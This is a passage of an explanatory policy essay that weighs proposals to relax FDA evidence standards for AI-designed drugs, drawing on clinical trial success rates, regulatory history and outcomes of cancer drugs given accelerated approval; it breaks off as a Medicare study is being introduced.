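# Should evidence standards be relaxed for interventions designed by powerful AI?

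## What a new drug must prove and where the bar can be lowered

Evidence standards set how much proof a company must give a regulator before it may sell a product that could harm people or fail to help them. The standards for medicines are strict. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company sell a new drug only after studies in people have shown that the drug is acceptably safe and does what the company claims. Those studies usually take years, and most candidates fail. Some AI developers and policy writers now propose lighter standards for AI-designed products, meaning those for which an AI system chose the target (the molecule or process in the body that a drug acts on), the design, or both. They expect these products to work far more often than today's candidates do, which would let regulators ask for less proof of each one. Judging the proposal requires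 knowing what proof regulators ask for now and what each part of it is for.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Suppose a company has a new pill for a form of lung cancer. Researchers would test it first on cells and then on animals, to see whether it attacks tumours and whether it poisons the animal. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) followed 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Of those whose first animal study was at least ten years old, half had reached some study in humans, about 40% had reached a randomized trial, and 5% had been approved. A randomized trial assigns people by chance to the treatment or to a comparison, so that researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the treatment. The review also found 86% agreement between positive animal results and positive human results, so misleading animal results don't fully explain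 why so few treatments were approved. Ineichen and colleagues suspect that both the animal studies and the early human studies were weakly designed, which would make positive early results easy to get.

Before testing a drug in people, the company must send the FDA animal toxicity data, manufacturing details and a plan for the first trial. FDA reviewers then have 30 days to object. Three phases of human trials follow, and the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients, gives their usual size and length. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, calculated how many candidates get through each phase, using 10,954 development programs from 2014 to 2023. A program is one drug tested for one indication, meaning a particular disease and group of patients.

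| Stage | People | Usual length | What researchers or reviewers want to learn | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | What dose the body tolerates, and the immediate side effects | 47.3% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | More about safety, first signs of an effect, how to design Phase 3 | 28.0% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug benefits patients, and its rarer side effects | 55.0% |
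| Review | None | Months | Whether the evidence meets the legal standard | 91.8% |

Multiplying the four rates gives an overall success rate of 6.7%. Of 1,000 programs that enter Phase 1, 473 go on to Phase 2, about 132 to Phase 3, about 73 to review and 67 to the market. The overall rate varies by field, from 19.1% for blood diseases to 4.5% for respiratory diseases. For cancer drugs, including the invented pill, it is 4.7%.

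Companies stop some programs for commercial reasons, but most stopped programs are drugs that failed. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, reviewed six decades of published figures and attributed about 77% of failures to biology, mostly because the drugs worked too poorly or did too much harm. Several of these reviewers belong to groups that campaign against animal testing, so they have a reason to stress failure. But the overall failure rate they report for the 2010s, about 91%, is slightly lower than the one Chancellor's numbers imply and almost the same as their rate for the 1960s. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reported that industry-wide success rates in the latest year were level with the year before.

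The Phase 3 success rate matters most for the argument about AI. A drug that reaches Phase 3 has looked promising in animals and in two rounds of human trials, and its company believes in it enough to pay for the most expensive trials. It still has only about an even chance of reaching the market (55.0% × 91.8% is roughly 50%).

### What Congress required in 1962

Until 1938 a company could sell a medicine in the United States without first showing a regulator anything. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, a short history published by the FDA, describes Banbar, a mixture containing milk sugar and horsetail that was sold as a diabetes cure and that some diabetics took in place of insulin. The FDA seized it in the mid-1930s, but had to prove that the seller meant to deceive. The seller produced thank-you letters from customers. Officials matched a sample of the letters to death certificates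 showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The court found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on the market.

In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, which nobody had tested on animals or people, killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit safety data before selling a drug, but it did not require evidence that the drug worked. Hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver began in 1958 showed how weak that evidence could be. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, later recalled that companies gave samples to doctors and collected letters in return that said, "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine." Reform had been stuck for years when thalidomide, a sleeping drug popular in Europe, was found to cause severe birth defects. Congress then quickly passed a law requiring companies to prove that their drugs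 worked. That requirement owed more to the hearings than to thalidomide, because the thalidomide disaster was a failure of safety.

Under the US *Drug Amendments of 1962*, the FDA must refuse to approve a drug if there is no "substantial evidence" that it will have the effect its maker claims. Congress defined the phrase as "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including studies in people, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has that effect. The legal wording is mild. Junod notes that Congress passed over stronger terms such as "preponderance of evidence", and that a new drug did not have to be better than the old ones. But the law is strict about the kind of evidence required. A company needs controlled studies, however many doctors are satisfied with the drug.

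The reason, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010), is that a trial is meant to separate the drug's effect from spontaneous changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. Any of these could explain why eight patients got along fine. In 1970, when the FDA was clearing out older drugs that had come to market on safety data alone, it required at least two positive studies from any company that wanted a hearing. By the end of 1971 dozens of companies had asked for a hearing, and the FDA had not found one case where the data justified granting it. Two randomized trials became the usual expectation for new drugs too, but in June 2026 the FDA proposed making one trial with supporting evidence the default, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains.

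### Benefits, stand-ins and missing comparisons

Clinical benefit is an improvement in how patients feel, function or survive. For the lung cancer pill, it might be easier breathing or longer overall survival (the time from starting treatment to death from any cause). Survival takes a long time to measure, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for clinical benefit. Here it would be tumour shrinkage on a scan, which doctors can read within months. Ramachandran (2025), in *Written Testimony of Reshma Ramachandran*, told a US Senate committee that surrogates make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper. But a surrogate can improve without the patient benefiting, because the tumour can grow back or the drug can cause harm that cancels the gain.

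In a single-arm trial, everyone gets the treatment, so there is no comparison group. The company might give its pill to 100 patients and report that tumours shrank in 30. Lung tumours rarely shrink on their own, so this is fair evidence that the pill acts on tumours. It is poor evidence about survival, because nobody knows how long those 100 people would have lived without the pill, and the doctors who enrolled them may have picked fitter patients. The British statistician A. Bradford Hill and his colleagues dealt with that bias in a trial of the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis, published in 1948. The drug was scarce, so they chose at random which patients got it.

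Since 1992 the FDA has also offered accelerated approval, a pathway that grew out of the AIDS epidemic. For a serious disease with an unmet need, the agency may approve a drug based on a surrogate endpoint that it judges reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that the drug has that benefit. For the pill, that could be a randomized trial comparing patients' overall survival with that of patients on the standard treatment. If the trial succeeds, the FDA grants regular approval. If it fails or the company never completes it, the FDA may withdraw the drug, though Ramachandran points out that the agency has left some drugs on sale after failed trials.

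The law firm Morgan Lewis argues in *Conditional Approval Proposals for FDA* that "conditional approval" is a misnomer for this pathway, because the FDA holds these drugs to the same legal standard as all others and merely accepts substantial evidence of an effect on the surrogate. The firm reserves the term for proposals that would go further and let drugs onto the market on early data or a plausible mechanism. That seems right as a description of the law. But a patient with lung cancer wants to know whether the pill will prolong life, and nobody can say when the drug receives accelerated approval. It is therefore more useful to define conditional approval broadly, as any approval that a regulator gives before full proof, on condition that the proof follows. The European and Japanese early pathways also fit this definition.

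### Saving time and lowering proof

Some measures bring a drug to patients sooner without changing the required proof. The FDA can review applications faster and cut paperwork. Companies can recruit patients more quickly and leave shorter gaps between trials, and they have plenty of room to improve. Roland found that development times in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade because trials ran longer, in large part because of slow enrolment, and companies waited longer between trials. The 1962 act gives the FDA 180 days to decide on an application and defines substantial evidence in a separate clause, so Congress could halve the time limit without changing the definition.

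Other measures reduce the evidence required, and each leaves the regulator less sure about something different. If a trial measures a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, the regulator has to guess whether patients will live longer or feel better. Without a comparison group, it cannot separate the drug's effect on survival from how long the patients would have lived anyway. Smaller trials are more likely to miss rare side effects. If a drug seriously harms one user in 1,000, the chance of seeing even one case is about 26% when 300 people take it and about 95% when 3,000 do.

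With fewer trials or a looser statistical threshold, more useless drugs pass by chance. By convention, researchers call a trial positive only if a useless drug would look that good by chance no more than about one time in 40. A useless drug will therefore pass a single trial about once in 40 attempts, and two independent trials about once in 1,600. If the regulator relaxed the threshold to one in ten, four times as many useless drugs would pass a single trial. According to Ramachandran, two-thirds of new drug approvals already relied on a single pivotal trial (the trial on which a regulator mainly bases an approval) as of 2024, up from less than a third in 2011.

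Finally, a regulator can postpone part of the proof until after the drug goes on sale. This lowers the standard of proof for release even if every promised study is eventually completed, because patients take the drug before the results are in.

Nearly everything in this second list also saves time, which is why people confuse relaxing the evidence standard with meeting it sooner. The difference is what the regulator knows when the drug is released. If an AI system finds enough patients for the lung cancer trial in two months instead of the expected twelve, the regulator gets the same data ten months earlier. If the company instead stops after its single-arm trial, the pill also reaches patients earlier, but nobody knows whether it lengthens their lives. The distinction isn't perfectly clean, because rushing a review may reduce scrutiny even when the formal requirement doesn't change. Ramachandran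 cites research that links later safety problems to approvals the FDA made close to its review deadline.

### Two ways to be wrong

When a regulator allows a useless or harmful drug onto the market, the people who take it suffer most. They endure its side effects and may miss out on a better treatment, as diabetics did when they chose Banbar over insulin. Taxpayers may also pay for the drug because, as Morgan Lewis notes, Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans on low incomes, must cover almost every drug the FDA approves, including those with accelerated approval.

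Delaying a good drug harms patients who would have lived longer or better with it. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a polemic against the agency, argues that on balance the FDA kills more people than it saves, and cites Sam Peltzman's 1973 cost-benefit study of the 1962 law. Despite the source's bias, the harm from delay is real, and officials have reason to give it too little weight, because people injured by an approved drug can be identified and may sue, while patients who die waiting usually don't know there was a drug to wait for.

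Long delays can happen even when good evidence already exists. The British naval surgeon James Lind gave a different remedy to each of six pairs of sailors with scurvy, and the pair who got oranges and lemons recovered. Lind published the result in 1753, but the navy did not begin supplying citrus to its ships until 1795. A weaker standard of proof would not have shortened this delay, because the navy was slow to act on evidence it already had.

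Saving time reduces the harm from delay and, if reviewers remain as careful, adds little to the harm from bad releases. Requiring less proof also reduces the harm from delay, but it lets through more bad products, and how many more depends on how many candidates are good to begin with. If the FDA had released every drug that entered Phase 3 in Chancellor's data, about half would have been drugs that in fact never reached the market. If nineteen in twenty would have succeeded, only one in twenty of the released drugs would have been a failure. A product's prior is the probability that it works, as judged before anyone has its trial results. The case for lighter standards depends on the claim that AI-designed products have a high prior.

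A company can support that claim partly with data about the product, such as how tightly the molecule binds to its target, what it did in animals, and how the first patients fared. Regulators already look at such data. The 1962 definition makes no allowance for a drug's origin, such as its design by a particular AI system. Experts must judge from controlled studies whether the drug has its effect, whoever or whatever designed it. One clause of the same act does take a maker's record into account. The government at that time certified antibiotics in batches, and Congress told officials considering an exemption to ask, among other things, whether the manufacturer had produced fifty consecutive batches of the same drug or class of drugs that met the rules within eighteen months. The exemption covered only batch certification. The dispute over AI-designed products is about whether a product's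 origin, including its designer's record, could justify relaxing the trial requirements themselves, as distinct from data about the product.

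## Who wants lighter proof for AI-designed products, and why

The fullest case for changing the rules comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, discusses how governments should respond to AI that may soon outdo people at most intellectual work. One part covers fields that AI is likely to speed up, using medicine as its example.

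### Amodei's argument

Amodei expects AI to produce many more drug candidates for regulators to review. He expects these drugs to have larger effects and fewer safety problems, because AI will be better at optimising them and perhaps at understanding the underlying biology. Some would treat diseases that no drug has treated successfully, and others would belong to new classes of therapy.

A typical candidate takes seven to eight years to get through the process at the FDA or its European counterpart, and Amodei blames this partly on "pessimistic assumptions". Regulators demand many stages of testing because candidates often don't work, and often have serious safety problems even when they do. Those assumptions are accurate for today's candidates, since only about one in 15 gets from Phase 1 to the market. Amodei argues that this will change, and that AI will overload any regulator that hasn't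 adjusted.

He proposes two changes. First, agencies should write standards now for accepting AI simulation and analysis in place of slower experiments, from animal toxicity tests to the comparison groups in human trials, so that companies can use each method as soon as it works. Second, agencies should consider "more radical and flexible mechanisms for accelerated approval", because he expects many treatments that "work really well out of the blue" and doesn't want excessive scepticism to delay them. He doesn't describe such a mechanism, so it's unclear how much evidence it would require or what would happen to a drug that later failed. He makes the second proposal conditional on his predictions about AI being right, and he warns against reforms that would lead to "a crop of snake-oil drugs".

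Of Amodei's reasons, only the high prior supports asking for less proof. Having many more candidates is a reason to hire more reviewers or give them better tools. If companies submitted ten times as many drugs and the success rate stayed the same, ten times as many useless ones would pass any given test, and a lighter test would let through even more. Larger effects already help companies under the existing rules, as Amodei says, because a big effect shows up in a smaller trial and can lead to accelerated approval.

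Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei asks for stricter regulation of AI itself. He wants independent testers to examine every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. He treats AI and medicine differently because he thinks AI may produce dangers that emerge very quickly and that nobody has experience handling. In medicine, he worries more about regulators slowing progress than about them missing a serious risk.

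This argument has some merit, because a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it and a regulator can withdraw it, while a dangerous AI model could hurt people who never used it. But the argument relies on medical regulators knowing the dangers they face, and Amodei also predicts entirely new forms of therapy, for which experience with pills and antibodies would be a poorer guide.

### Three other calls for change

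OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its own proposals two months earlier in *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026). The company does not ask for weaker proof. It wants better access to medical data, AI systems for universities and national laboratories, training for scientists, and public investment in laboratories, manufacturing and trial capacity. It also attributes the delay to trials rather than FDA review. Average trial time rose from 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018, while the FDA's review time has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992. On those figures, even an instant review would shorten the combined time for trials and review by only about a tenth.

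The economist Alex Tabarrok goes further and questions the randomized trial itself. In Marginal Revolution's *AI and the FDA*, published in September 2025, he agreed with the policy writer Dean Ball's forecast that companies will soon announce computer-validated drugs in batches while the FDA's backlog reaches record highs. He called the randomized trial a major advance but "in some sense primitive". A mechanic who has found the fault in a car fixes it without running a trial, and Tabarrok argued that medicine should become more like that as knowledge of the body grows. He also argued that trials report average effects, which mean less as doctors learn to tell patients apart. Within a few years, for example, researchers had split breast cancer into four types and then ten.

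The comparison holds where doctors understand a disease as well as a mechanic understands an engine, and can quickly see whether the treatment worked. A car was designed by engineers and doesn't get better by itself, and the mechanic can test a repair by turning the key. A drug for heart disease may take years to show its effect, and some of the patients would have done well without it. Biological knowledge is not yet good enough to replace trials, since about half of the drugs that enter Phase 3 don't reach the market. The point about averages is sound, but it doesn't remove the need for trials. Researchers can run a randomized trial in one of the ten types of breast cancer, although they will struggle to find enough patients as the types multiply.

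In the nearer term, Tabarrok hopes AI will find new uses for drugs already on sale, which American doctors may prescribe for any condition. AI would then choose only the disease, not the drug's target or design. His example is dexamethasone, an old steroid that doctors began giving to COVID patients within hours of a good result, without waiting for the FDA. The example is a strong argument against making doctors wait for permission, but a weak one against randomized trials, because the result came from a large randomized trial, RECOVERY.

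In May 2026, after FDA Commissioner Marty Makary left the agency, Joe Lonsdale set out what his venture capital firm, 8VC, wanted from a successor in *What America Needs from a New FDA Commissioner*. Most of the list concerns speed. Lonsdale would let third parties or leading hospitals clear Phase 1 trials instead of the FDA, drop 12 to 18 months of laboratory and animal work that he says Australia has shown to be unnecessary, and shorten the gaps between phases. He also wants the FDA to approve more surrogate endpoints, because he says this draws money and talent into research on a disease. He credits one such endpoint, progression-free survival (how long patients live without their cancer growing or spreading), with driving many of the advances in cancer treatment. This argument hardly depends on AI, because if it works, it also applies to drugs that chemists designed by hand.

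| Who | Faster process | New methods | Lower proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Common approval rules among allied countries | AI simulation and analysis, once they work | "More radical and flexible" early approval, with no details |
| OpenAI | More trial and laboratory capacity, easier access to data | AI tools for running trials and choosing patients | None |
| Tabarrok | A less backlogged FDA | Treatment based on each patient's biology | Less reliance on randomized trials |
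| Lonsdale | Quicker Phase 1, shorter gaps between phases | Digital measurements, records of how untreated patients fare | More surrogate endpoints |

The middle column is the hardest to classify. Accepting an AI method in place of an experiment lowers the standard of proof, however advanced the method is, unless researchers have checked it against what happened to real patients and found that it predicts as well as the experiment. The same applies to surrogate endpoints, so Lonsdale's request could be harmless for one disease and harmful for another.

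### Matching the proof to the remaining doubt

Two critics, law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and pharmaceutical scientist Sarfaraz Niazi, turned that distinction into a general rule in *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, published by the Petrie-Flom Center in August 2026. They argue that AI may make it much easier to find a promising molecule but does little to shorten the work of proving that the molecule helps patients. They don't defend every existing test, though. They want the FDA to name the uncertainty that each major requirement is meant to resolve, accept a validated model, laboratory data or a small study if that can resolve it, and insist on a randomized trial if nothing else can.

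Epstein and Niazi cite biosimilars, which are near copies of complex biological medicines, as a case where a trial may add little. Laboratory instruments can compare the copy with the original in great detail. When the two match in structure and function, retesting the benefit in patients may teach researchers almost nothing. At the other extreme, they imagine an Alzheimer's drug that acts on a target nobody has shown to matter in people. For that drug, they write, "no algorithm's confidence can substitute for a real trial."

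Biosimilars need less evidence because the original drug has already been tested in patients, which gives good reason to expect the biosimilar to work. The case for lighter proof of AI-designed drugs therefore depends heavily on which part the AI system supplied. If it designed a new molecule for a target that existing drugs already hit with good results, the main doubts are whether the molecule reaches the target in the body and what else it does there. If the AI system also picked the target, nobody knows whether hitting it helps patients at all, however well the molecule is designed.

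As safeguards, Epstein and Niazi add that companies should test their models against patient outcomes and not just against other models, reviewers should be able to see the training data and the ways a model fails, and monitoring should continue after approval. The weak point of their rule is the amount of work it requires. Somebody has to decide how much uncertainty remains about each drug, the company will tend to claim that very little does, and reviewers will have to argue each case just as the number of candidates grows.

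This is close to Amodei's position on new methods, since he also wants agencies to accept them only once they work. They disagree about drugs for which there is no validated substitute for the trial. Amodei would have regulators consider a new form of early approval for these drugs, while Epstein and Niazi would still require the trial.

### Why a better drug may not mean a faster trial

Earlier in 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that as AI gets better at designing drugs, trials might take a year. Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded a campaign for more and faster trials, replied in the Asimov Press essay *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that he had conflated the chance that a drug succeeds with how long it takes to find out. She argues that improving the first does little to shorten the second, which depends on recruiting patients, supplying hospitals,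 satisfying regulators and waiting for the body to respond.

Her main example is osteoporosis, the bone-thinning disease that mostly affects women after menopause. Researchers can reproduce it well in rats by removing the ovaries, and drugs that work in these rats usually work in women. About 84% of Phase 3 trials in osteoporosis succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Even with this high chance of success, the trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion, because researchers have to wait for enough fractures to compare the groups. Only two drug candidates remain in late-stage development.

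Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 4% of women on the standard treatment break a hip within three years, and that a new drug cuts this by 30%, to 2.8%. A trial would need about 9,600 women to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. That figure depends on how rare fractures are and how well the drug works. It is the same whether the company gave the drug a 10% or a 99% chance of success beforehand.

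If the drug instead cut fractures by 60%, to 1.6%, about 2,000 women would be enough. The company could also enrol 9,600 and finish early, because it would need to see only about 50 fractures instead of 330. If fractures came at a steady rate and the drug worked immediately, the trial would reach 50 in roughly seven months.

Teslo is right that confidence in a drug doesn't shorten its trial, but a much more effective drug would, and Amodei predicts such drugs too. She accepts in a footnote that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, though she doesn't think this is a general solution. Researchers would also learn little from a seven-month trial about whether the benefit lasts or what harm appears in the second year.

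Teslo also considers the reply that trials would become a formality if AI made success nearly certain. She answers that every drug must still show a benefit on some endpoint, but here she assumes what is in dispute, because a regulator could waive that requirement. Her better answer is that developers train most of today's drug-discovery systems on data from cells and animals, which capture human biology imperfectly. Near-certainty about human results will therefore require far more data from humans, which means running more trials first.

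Osteoporosis also gives supporters of lighter standards an argument, because candidates usually succeed and the cost of proof has driven companies away. They could fairly ask what the fracture trials add. Part of the answer is that about one Phase 3 trial in six still fails. Teslo herself wants a cheaper endpoint, and describes a 12-year effort to get the FDA to accept bone density in place of fractures. She also cites a 2015 study that supports Lonsdale on investment. Private research spending was 112% higher for blood cancers, where about 92% of approvals used short-term surrogates, than for solid tumours, where about half did. Quick endpoints do attract money, but investors care about how soon they can sell a drug, so their spending isn't evidence that a surrogate predicts longer life.

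### Speeding up the proof

Teslo's alternative is to run more trials, and faster, especially small early ones. *Clinic-in-the-Loop* describes how these produced CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove some of a patient's immune cells, engineer them to recognise a cancer and put them back. The first versions killed tumour cells in the laboratory but did little for patients. In trials that usually had fewer than ten participants, researchers tracked the engineered cells in the blood and found that they attacked the cancer but soon faded. Other scientists already knew that such cells need a second signal to stay active, so the next designs supplied one. In one patient in a study published in 2011, a very small dose of the new cells multiplied more than a thousandfold.

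In 2017 the FDA approved the first CAR-T therapy, for children and young adults with a leukaemia that had come back or resisted treatment. In the Phase 2 trial behind the approval, 82% of treated patients went into complete remission. Five-year survival later reached about 55 to 60%, up from 10 to 20%. The case is relevant to Amodei's worry about excessive scepticism because the agency accepted a dramatic effect without waiting for Phase 3. The approval also followed nearly two decades of human studies. The second signal built into the engineered cells worked better than its designers expected.

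To get more trials of this kind, Teslo would copy Australia, where most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator. She reports that Australian sites begin dosing patients about twice as fast as American ones, although her evidence is informal interviews with people in the industry.

The US government has moved some way in this direction. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, estimates that its Operation TrialBlazer programme could halve the time trials take in the United States, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026). The programme's pilot scheme for first human trials opened in September 2026. Companies in the scheme work with research institutions and send the FDA each part of an application as they finish it. The FDA has also clarified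 how much manufacturing data a Phase 1 trial needs, because some companies had been sending more than necessary, and says this could save 6 to 12 months.

These measures don't change the final proof required, but TrialBlazer also includes the FDA's June proposal on single pivotal trials, which does. Such a package combines quicker paperwork with a changed standard, so anyone judging it has to assess the two separately.

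Real-time trials are a clearer example of faster proof. Hospitals normally send results to the company, which analyses them and passes them to the FDA much later. In April 2026 the FDA announced two trials that would report safety signals and results as they came in, one by AstraZeneca in a lymphoma and the other by Amgen in a lung cancer. The FDA's *Agency unveils real-time trial proofs-of-concept and upcoming pilot program* gives the long-term aim as "continuous" trials with little or no pause between phases. According to Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time*, Makary told reporters that 45% of the time between Phase 1 and an application is "dead time", and the agency's chief AI officer hoped to save 20 to 40% of overall trial time. The pilot has yet to test these hopes. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that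 companies and academics have asked the FDA to say what the pilot is for and how it will measure success.

Checking results as they arrive also raises the chance that a useless drug passes. That chance is one in 40 only if researchers check once, at the end of the trial. If they check five times at evenly spaced points, and stop as soon as the result clears the same threshold, it rises to about one in 14. Trial designers therefore set stricter thresholds for early checks. A real-time trial needs them too, or it will unintentionally lower the standard of proof.

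The FDA has also tried to speed up its own reviews. Makary's national priority voucher programme, announced in June 2025, aimed to cut reviews of selected drugs from 10–12 months to one or two, but it did not change the legal standard for approval. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, counted 22 vouchers and 12 approvals, several of which came at least eight months ahead of the usual schedule.

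Critics doubted that the scrutiny stayed the same. Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School said in PBS's *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* that the FDA could not review drugs in equal detail in one to two months. PBS also reported that staff working on an anti-obesity pill had heard they could skip some regulatory steps to meet the deadline. Others objected to the involvement of political appointees. According to *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026), Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania called the programme "the worst of both worlds" because it risked political influence while many of the drugs might have qualified for other pathways anyway. The FDA did approve one voucher drug, for pancreatic cancer, on a timeline typical of breakthrough cancer drugs.

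On 12 November 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the pilot programme. HHS says the pilot is continuing, but McGovern notes that nobody has received a new voucher since Makary left in May.

### Who stands to gain

Several of the people making these arguments would profit if they won. Anthropic has bought Coefficient Bio, a startup that uses AI to discover drugs, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), and Amodei thanks Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, for comments on his essay. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) launched a model for drug research in the same month that OpenAI published its report. The model's first users included Amgen and Moderna, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Takes on Google With New AI Model Aimed at Drug Discovery* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI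 role in life sciences* called the report a policy pitch. Lonsdale discloses that 8VC has money in biotechnology. Some critics have financial interests too. Niazi develops biological drugs, and companies that make biosimilars would save money if the FDA stopped asking for the trials he considers unnecessary.

None of this shows that anyone is wrong, because whether AI-designed drugs will work more often doesn't depend on who owns shares. People with a stake in a field often know it best. They also sometimes argue for things that could inconvenience them, as Amodei does when he asks for tests that could block Anthropic's models.

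Someone's interest in lighter proof matters more when outsiders can't check their claims. A company knows how many AI-designed candidates it dropped, but outsiders may not, and the company has an incentive to publicize the ones that did well. A regulator should ask for the full list of candidates, including the failures, before relaxing standards because of a high reported success rate.

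## What became of cancer drugs approved early in the United States

The FDA publicly lists every cancer indication that received accelerated approval and shows whether the drug later gained regular approval, left the market or still awaits a result, so outsiders can see the failures as well as the successes. Cancer drugs received more than 80% of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020, as Naci, Shahzad and colleagues note in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (2025). They provide most of the evidence on what happens when a regulator approves a drug before the proof is complete and asks for the rest later.

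### Regular approval without a proven benefit

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 cancer indications that the FDA approved early between 2013 and 2017, so each company had at least five years to finish its confirmatory trials. The FDA had converted 63% of the indications to regular approval, 22% were withdrawn from the market, and 15% were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years. Yet confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 43% of the 46 indications.

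The FDA converted 29 indications to regular approval, 10 were withdrawn, and 7 remained open. Across all three groups, 20 were shown to help patients live longer or better. Even if all 20 were among the 29, the FDA gave regular approval to at least nine without such evidence.

This can happen because the confirmatory trial may also use a surrogate endpoint. Suppose the FDA approves the lung cancer pill early because tumours shrank in 30 of 100 patients. The company then runs a randomized trial that measures progression-free survival. Tumours stay under control for seven months with the pill and five without it, and the FDA accepts this as clinical benefit and grants regular approval. The second trial is better than the first because it has a comparison group. But nobody has shown that patients live longer or feel better, and the company is no longer required to test whether they do.

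AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* reports which endpoints supported the 48 conversions in a wider group of approvals from 2013 to 2023. Its percentages work out to 21 conversions based on progression-free survival, 19 on overall survival and seven on tumour shrinkage. In the remaining case, the FDA converted the approval despite a negative trial. Edward Cliff, one of the researchers, pointed out that conversion also makes it harder for the FDA to withdraw the drug or insist on further trials.

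Sometimes the confirmatory trial studies different patients from those covered by the early approval. In 62% of conversions from early to regular approval, the indication changed, most often to patients at an earlier stage of treatment. A drug may help those patients but do little for the sicker ones who received it first. Oncology Nursing News' *Less than half of recently approved cancer drugs show a clinical benefit* quotes Cliff naming ibrutinib, in mantle cell lymphoma, as a drug whose change of indication left questions about the original one.

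The 57% of approvals without a proven benefit may include some drugs that work. Seven of them had no result yet, and some trials may have been unable to detect a real benefit. The FDA had thought a benefit reasonably likely for all 39 indications that it later converted to regular approval or that left the market, but about half had a proven benefit.

### Which drugs failed, and which took longest

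A longer record shows that some failures were partly predictable. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) examined 167 indications that the FDA approved early from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 102 had been converted to regular approval, 31 had been withdrawn and 34 were still unresolved. Of the 133 pivotal trials behind the converted and withdrawn indications, 68% were single-arm trials and 84% used tumour response as the main measure. The median trial had 130 patients.

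The researchers graded each pivotal trial on a European Society for Medical Oncology scale that takes account of outcomes, side effects and quality of life. Two-thirds of the trials received a low grade. The odds of withdrawal were 4.6 times as high for drugs with low-graded trials as for the others, although the uncertainty was wide (1.5 to 14.3 times). The odds were about three-quarters lower for drugs with "breakthrough" status, which the FDA gives when early results suggest a large improvement over existing treatment, and also for drugs designed to target tumours with a particular genetic change.

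Both findings give some support to the idea of a prior, since a large early effect and a well-understood target each made success more likely. But these predictors were imprecise. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, a companion paper by Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), reports grades separately for the drugs that converted to regular approval, so the withdrawal rate for each grade group can be calculated. About 28% of the drugs with a low grade left the market (24 of 86), compared with 11% of those with a better one (5 of 44). A regulator that refused every drug with a low grade would have avoided 24 of the 29 withdrawals, but would also have rejected 62 drugs that later gained regular approval.

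Some of those 62 were probably much better than they first looked. Among the drugs that the FDA converted to regular approval, 12% had received a high grade at accelerated approval, but 47% of the gradable confirmatory trials received one. However, only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials showed longer survival.

Drugs whose confirmatory trials showed longer survival also moved from accelerated to regular approval sooner, in a median of 2.2 years compared with 3.7 for the others. Large effects take less time to detect, and a company that expects good results has more reason to hurry. Drugs took longer if their labels carried the FDA's most serious safety warning (4.6 years against 2.9) or if the confirmatory trial hadn't started by the time of accelerated approval (5.6 against 2.8).

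This difference in speed puts more patients on the weaker drugs. Suppose 500 patients a month start each of two new drugs. One works, and its trial finishes in 16 months. The other doesn't work and stays in its early-approval period for 36 months. In those periods, 8,000 people start the first drug and 18,000 start the second, so nearly 70% of the early patients take the drug that doesn't work. The uptake figure is invented, but the two periods are close to the averages that Naci and colleagues found for breast cancer drugs with and without a survival benefit.

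### What early access gained for patients

Naci and colleagues studied the pathway's effect on patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over. For each of 90 cancer indications that the FDA approved early from 2012 to 2020, they estimated how many people started the drug between its accelerated approval and its conversion to regular approval or withdrawal, or by the end of 2020 if neither had happened. They assumed these people could not have had the drug without the pathway. They then compared these patients' expected survival and drug costs, up to the end of 2022, with those of similar patients on the older treatment.

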